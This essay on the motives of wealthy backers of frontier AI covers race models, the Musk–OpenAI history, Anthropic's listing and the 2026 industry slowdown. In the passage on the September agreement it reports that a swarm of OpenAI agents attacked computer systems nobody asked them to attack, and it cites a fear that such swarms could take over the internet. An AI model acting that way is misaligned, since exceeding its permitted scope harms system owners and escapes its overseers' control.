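A person with equal stakes in every team would care little about which one won. If such owners set the teams' policies, enmity between the teams would fall, and so would the danger. A backer with everything in one company would care much more about that company winning. The investor's $800 million may do less harm spread across rival companies than in one, but only if the companies' managers act on their investors' interests.

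In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge about rivals makes the race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that openness makes restraint easier. The results differ because of timing. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their level of safety once, so a team that learns it has a close rival can respond only by cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other continuously and can punish cheating. Real companies are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, since they release new models every few months and can respond to one another.

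### Fear of a rival's control

Some wealthy people may back frontier AI less to win the race than to keep others from winning it. A hostile government or rival faction that controlled AI might expropriate them, which makes staying out less attractive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this fear between two countries that can each pause or race, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The result depends largely on how bad each country thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.

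Two countries competing to develop AI will both race if they fear catastrophe too little, especially when they are nearly level, and both will pause if they fear it enough. At intermediate levels of fear, both may prefer a joint pause but worry that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the weaker country races to catch up. A joint pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage. Credible promises to share the benefits of AI, or to respect the losers' property, could therefore slow a race by making defeat less frightening.

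The fear is a reason to back a particular company only if its leaders would treat the backer better than their rivals would. Supporters of rival companies have the same fear, so money that reassures one company's supporters makes the others feel less safe, and they may respond by spending more.

### Influence over how AI behaves

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on the choices of the people who build it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. A backer who could improve those choices might reduce the danger by taking part. The ε in the break-even condition would then be negative, and backing would be worthwhile even without a financial gain.

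In Gan's model, if all three companies raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. The reduction would be partly offset because the companies would also race faster. With the same share of computing power for safety and a common limit on capability research, the chance would be 4 per cent.

Most shareholders have too few votes to exert such influence. A large backer can set conditions before investing but has much less leverage afterwards, particularly if others would have invested without conditions.

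### The hope of a longer life

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, which gives people who are old or sick a reason to want it sooner. But faster development could also kill them. Suppose the cures arrive at the end of the period in Gan's model. The common limit lengthens that period from 18 to 69 months if racing carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and to about 48 months if it carries a 25 per cent chance. These are a person's chances of living until the cures arrive:

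| Yearly chance of dying from other causes | Chance of catastrophe if companies race | Survival if they race | Survival under a common limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 75% | 23% | 66% |
| 6% | 25% | 68% | 75% |
| 20% | 75% | 18% | 26% |
| 20% | 25% | 54% | 39% |

An 80-year-old man has roughly a 6 per cent chance of dying each year, and he should prefer the common limit in both cases. Only a very sick person who thinks racing is fairly safe should prefer the race. A single backer's money also changes the date of the cures very little. If it brought them forward by one day, the 80-year-old's chance of living to see them would rise by about 0.016 percentage points, about twice the risk that the investor's $800 million was assumed to add. For a 40-year-old with a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of dying, the rise would be only 0.0005 points, far less than the added risk.

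### Losses that fall mostly on others

People may also back AI because they would bear little of the harm it could do. If a company worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose their $100 billion, but the law would not normally make them pay the other $900 billion. This gives them a reason to accept risks they would refuse if they had to pay for all the damage.

Shareholders would die with everyone else in an extinction, but each shareholder's life is only one of the eight billion that would be lost. The extinction risk added by the homeowner's $10,000 purchase cost the homeowner one cent, but it amounted to more than eight expected deaths across the world's population. Even if the whole $94 billion offering raised the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the homeowner's share would be nearly a tenth of an expected death.

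## What wealthy backers of AI have said and done

A selfish person could fund AI while fearing it, but the people who fund it may have different reasons. Their own accounts of their motives are weak evidence, because anyone raising money for a dangerous technology has an interest in sounding responsible. Their actions are better evidence, especially those that require a personal sacrifice.

### Rival explanations

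| Explanation | Conduct it predicts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary profit | Backers invest wherever they expect high returns, even in competing companies, and resist rules that cost them money |
| Belief in the benefits | They favour medicine and science even when other uses pay better |
| Disbelief in the danger | They spend little on safety and oppose safety laws |
| Fear of rivals | They fund a competitor when someone else gets ahead, and slow down only if others do |
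| Wish to steer AI | They pay for votes or board seats, and accept losses to make AI safer |
| Acceptance that machines should succeed people | They oppose human limits on AI and don't mind losing control |

One person can have several of these motives, and their relative strength can change as the sums of money grow.

### How fear of Google led to OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. When the two men and their colleagues announced OpenAI that December, they described it as a nonprofit with no need to make a financial return.

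According to Legum's *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (2026), Musk donated about $38 million to OpenAI. A donation earns no return, so ordinary profit is a poor explanation for it. Musk still says he wanted to offset Google's dominance, but he now adds that founding OpenAI, and the later split that produced Anthropic, sped up the race he had hoped to slow (The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026)).

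In 2017 Musk was negotiating to turn OpenAI into a company he would lead. Two of his co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to him that the proposed terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. They reminded him that he had worried about Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, becoming an AI dictator, and said they didn't want to make it possible for Musk to become one either.

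Money mattered by then too. In a 2017 diary entry that became evidence in the lawsuit, Brockman asked what would get him to $1 billion. OpenAI says that Musk wanted a majority stake partly to build up $80 billion for a city on Mars, though its account should be treated with caution because it was his opponent in court. Someone with that goal would have a use for more money even if they were already very rich.

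Musk left OpenAI in 2018, and a jury rejected his lawsuit against the company and Sam Altman in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict settled his legal claims but is little evidence of why anyone founded the company.

In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, about two weeks after incorporating his AI company, xAI. That summer he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause wasn't realistic. Fear of rivals could explain why he both signed the letter and started the company. An ordinary profit motive could too, since a pause would have helped a newcomer catch up.

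### Whether the backers believe in the danger

In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He wrote this ten months before OpenAI existed, so it is hard to believe the post was advertising. Critics often suspect that of such warnings, because a technology that could end the world must be powerful. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

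Anthropic sounds calmer when it addresses investors. Mowshowitz finds that in its filing the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a deposition that Altman once told her, wrongly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays this from press reports. If Murati is right, people who believe AI is dangerous may still cut corners on safety.

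Some other backers seem not to believe that AI will cause a catastrophe. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay that the idea of AI deciding to kill people is a category error, and he has funded both AI companies and opposition to state AI laws. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in 2017 that people who spread doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible", but by July 2025 he accepted that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. That September, he said of Meta's spending that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. He meant the risk of Meta missing out, so his main fear appears to be commercial.

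### Whether they want machines to take over

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is the best-known example of a wealthy person who accepts machine successors, though he has not set out this view in public and the evidence for it is second-hand. The physicist Max Tegmark, who says he was present, describes an argument in which Page told Elon Musk that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Musk says that Page called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans. Tegmark is the better witness, because Musk has competed with Google for years and tells the story to explain why he founded OpenAI.

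Other backers' own statements are more resigned than approving. Altman wrote in 2017 that people could either fade away after creating digital intelligence or merge with it, and he preferred the merger. Musk said in July 2025 that he had partly made peace with the possibility that AI would turn out badly, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". His reason is closer to curiosity than to any of the six explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, includes extending "the light of consciousness to the stars" in its mission. The phrase is not explicitly limited to human consciousness, but Musk has long used it when talking about human settlements.

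Little in these companies' conduct supports this explanation. They all pay researchers to keep AI under human control, and a person who welcomed machine successors would have no obvious reason to fund that work.

### Cures and commercial products

Amodei began as a biologist and says he entered AI because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. His September essay mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. That is a fair criticism of Amodei's reasoning, but it doesn't mean his belief is insincere.

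Hassabis has the best record of acting on such a belief. In 2022 DeepMind published predicted structures for about 200 million proteins and let anyone use them for free. He told the *Guardian* in 2025 that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and done more work of that kind. But after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged its two main AI laboratories under him to compete, and the competition changed his priorities.

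This motive is hard to separate from profit. A company that sells programming tools can use the money to build a larger model, which may later find cures. The medical work can also be lucrative. Smith says Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis founded within Google's parent, Alphabet, is worth about $50 billion.

### The fortunes at stake

SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June 2026 and raised $85.7 billion. Chowdhury (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO*, cites a regulatory filing showing that Musk has 48.4 per cent of the company and more than 82 per cent of the votes. Musk says that some of the shares become fully his only if SpaceX does extraordinarily well. Much of the company's value comes from rockets and satellites.

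Anthropic's listing followed on 19 November. The figures for its founders and corporate investors come from *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

| Owner | Holding | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | 48.4% of SpaceX | $907 billion in August |
| Amazon and Google | Stakes in Anthropic | $316 billion together |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | About 240 million shares each | $142 billion together |
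| About 5,300 Anthropic employees | Options and share awards | $230 billion together |

The last row is a rougher estimate. Smith quotes an estimate of $331 billion for a company worth $2 trillion. Scaling that down to the offering price gives about $230 billion, or an average of $44 million per person. People who joined early have far more than the average, and those who joined in 2026 have less.

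Each co-founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, for about $280 million. That was only 1.4 per cent of each founder's holding, but it could buy almost anything a person might want to consume. So wanting more personal comfort probably doesn't explain why they keep working, although wanting status, influence or money to give away might. Their charitable pledges are not legally binding and don't yet show what the founders will give up.

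Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, which makes direct profit a weak explanation for his early conduct. But he owned shares in other companies, some of which have done business with OpenAI, and running OpenAI has given him a great deal of influence.

### Investors that back several rivals

Large investors behave much as the profit explanation predicts. Google owns part of Anthropic while competing with it. MGX, an investment company set up by Abu Dhabi, has put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Funding all three makes sense for an oil state that wants a new source of income whichever company wins, whereas an investor that wanted one company's values to prevail would be unlikely to fund its competitors.

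Even Musk's companies do business with his rivals. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. That is $15 billion a year, about four fifths of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. If Musk were motivated mainly by fear of other AI companies, he would be reluctant to help them build better models, unless he feared Anthropic less than he feared OpenAI or Google.

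Companies that want to steer AI may accept money from people they distrust. In July 2025 *Wired* published a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf states. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He also argued that staying at the frontier would be much harder without the money. Amodei warns that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, so the memo shows how far competition had pushed him to accept a compromise he disliked.

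### Money in politics

Wealthy backers have funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, wants a single national policy instead of separate state laws. Its largest donors included Brockman, his wife and Andreessen's investment firm. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York politician who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own groups for state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

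Each side's spending serves the donor's business interests to some extent. Meta and OpenAI would avoid the cost of complying with many state laws, while rules that reward careful companies might help Anthropic win customers. But Anthropic's warnings about AI and its refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms also contributed to the hostile treatment described earlier, and a company interested only in profit could have kept quiet.

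Brockman's record is harder to interpret. On 30 November 2026 he and Altman published a memo asking for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes its warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control". A person can consistently oppose state laws and support national limits. But the memo cost Brockman nothing, while he gave millions to a group that fought a safety bill's sponsor, so the donations are better evidence of what he wanted in 2025. He may have changed his mind since.

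### The September agreement to slow down

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival companies endorsed a slowdown within nine hours of one another. Amodei published his essay that morning and gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

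Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk responded that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that companies needed to slow down, and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Musk had not joined earlier industry calls of this kind. Berkowitz does not mention Zuckerberg.

The endorsements weaken the idea that these leaders see no danger, but the leaders gave up little by making them. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice commercial advantage. It might even save money, since each company could spend less on keeping up with the others. Musk's company was behind the leading companies and would have gained from a slower race, as in 2023. Berkowitz also notes that the midterm elections were 51 days away and that politicians were proposing much harsher measures, including a ban on the most advanced AI. The leaders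 may have offered to slow down to avoid a worse outcome for the industry.

Altman appeared to give up something more concrete when he said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. The delay kept employees and investors from selling their shares on the stock market. But OpenAI later had to lower the valuation it was seeking because investors were less interested than expected, so weak demand could also have been a reason to wait.

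The companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September. VandeHei and Allen point out that by early December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

### What Anthropic gave up

In his November essay, Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside AI companies. The government could block dangerous training or releases. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one.

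Without waiting for legislation, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. He calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

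Forecasters have estimated how much time these steps would buy:

| Step | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | None given |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | 2 weeks until AI automates AI research | 37 days until superintelligence |
| Longer wait required by law | About 2 months until AI automates AI research, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days until superintelligence, for 60 days |

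Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The figure is small mainly because other research continues while pretraining is on hold. Gould and Bostock (2026) similarly argue in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that waiting periods have a limited effect because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates rely on models from the AI Futures Project, so they don't independently confirm each other. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but even the proposed law would add far less time than that.

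The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Releasing a model six weeks late could be a large sacrifice for Anthropic, because it could lose customers to a rival, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. But the company may recover much of the lost time if its research continues at nearly full speed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is making other sacrifices too, such as moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work. That move would slow the company for as long as it lasts.

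Anthropic's earlier record of restraint is mixed. It had a working version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company in the world, so Anthropic's decision may have cost it a lot of money. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training new models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors went ahead. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, though the November delay is a modest exception.

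Long-term commitments also make it more expensive to slow AI development. Anthropic has agreed to $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). It could use the equipment to serve customers during a slowdown, but it would need enough customers to cover the lease payments.

### The charge of protecting incumbents

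David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit. He argues that large companies can spread fixed costs over far more sales than small ones can. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would be less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but would bankrupt a start-up with sales of $20 million.

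This is a serious objection to any law that covers small companies, but Amodei's proposals are for frontier models and the companies that build them. A firm that adapts a small model for hospitals would be exempt unless lawmakers defined "frontier" very broadly. The waiting period would also hurt market leaders most, because it applies to models significantly more capable than existing ones and would give competitors time to catch up. A company that only wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to ask for it. Risk assessments and licensed testers are closer to what Sacks describes.

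VandeHei and Allen add that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download them and remove their safeguards. So excluding small companies would answer Sacks's objection but leave some of the risk in place.

In September Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said a refusal would show that they were seeking regulatory capture or trying to influence the election. The training delay meets at least part of that challenge, though it is too short to settle the matter. Sacks has also suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which helped set off the public alarm, was "orchestrated" (Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Many of his fellow venture capitalists would gain from weaker rules, so people on both sides of this dispute have a financial interest in it.

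In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed but does not trust Anthropic and OpenAI to design the solution.

### Wealthy people who pay for caution

Some rich people have donated heavily to reduce the danger from AI, with no financial return. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth about $665 million in 2021. The institute later organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, have funded much of the early research on AI safety.

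Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021. Tallinn later said that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that creating one was also a form of proliferation. He evidently accepted this drawback to try to influence AI development through one of the companies competing to build it.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funders are Moskovitz and his wife, promised OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's director joined OpenAI's board. The foundation said the main benefit would be a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. The director left the board in 2021.

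Two years later the board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. Almost all of OpenAI's employees, many of whom were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's poor explanation also motivated the employees. Still, the episode suggests that the formal power a backer gets by paying for a board seat may fail to stop a company once its staff and investors have enough to lose.

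### Motives the record cannot separate

For Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk, the easiest explanation to rule out is that they back AI because they don't believe it is dangerous. There is very little evidence that any backer, except perhaps Page, accepts machines as humanity's successors. The desire for profit explains the sovereign funds' investments well, but it doesn't explain Musk's original donation or the gifts to safety research.

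Profit, fear of rivals and the wish to steer AI are much harder to tell apart in the leaders of AI companies, because each is a reason to build the most capable model, and so to buy the same chips and hire the same researchers. Amodei accepts part of this difficulty, arguing that Anthropic's example influences other companies more when it is in the lead, but also that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

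A six-week delay is too short to force a company to choose between making AI much safer and keeping up with its rivals. The motives would lead to different choices if the company could make AI much safer only by falling far behind, with no prospect that its rivals would follow. A leader who wanted profit would refuse to fall behind, and one who feared rivals probably would too. One who wanted to make AI safer might accept, but might also refuse, believing that a company far behind has no influence.

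The record also leaves out many people who took the danger most seriously, because someone who declined to invest in an AI company for fear of a catastrophe usually made no announcement and appears in no filing. The backers' conduct therefore cannot show how often fear of AI keeps wealthy people from investing.
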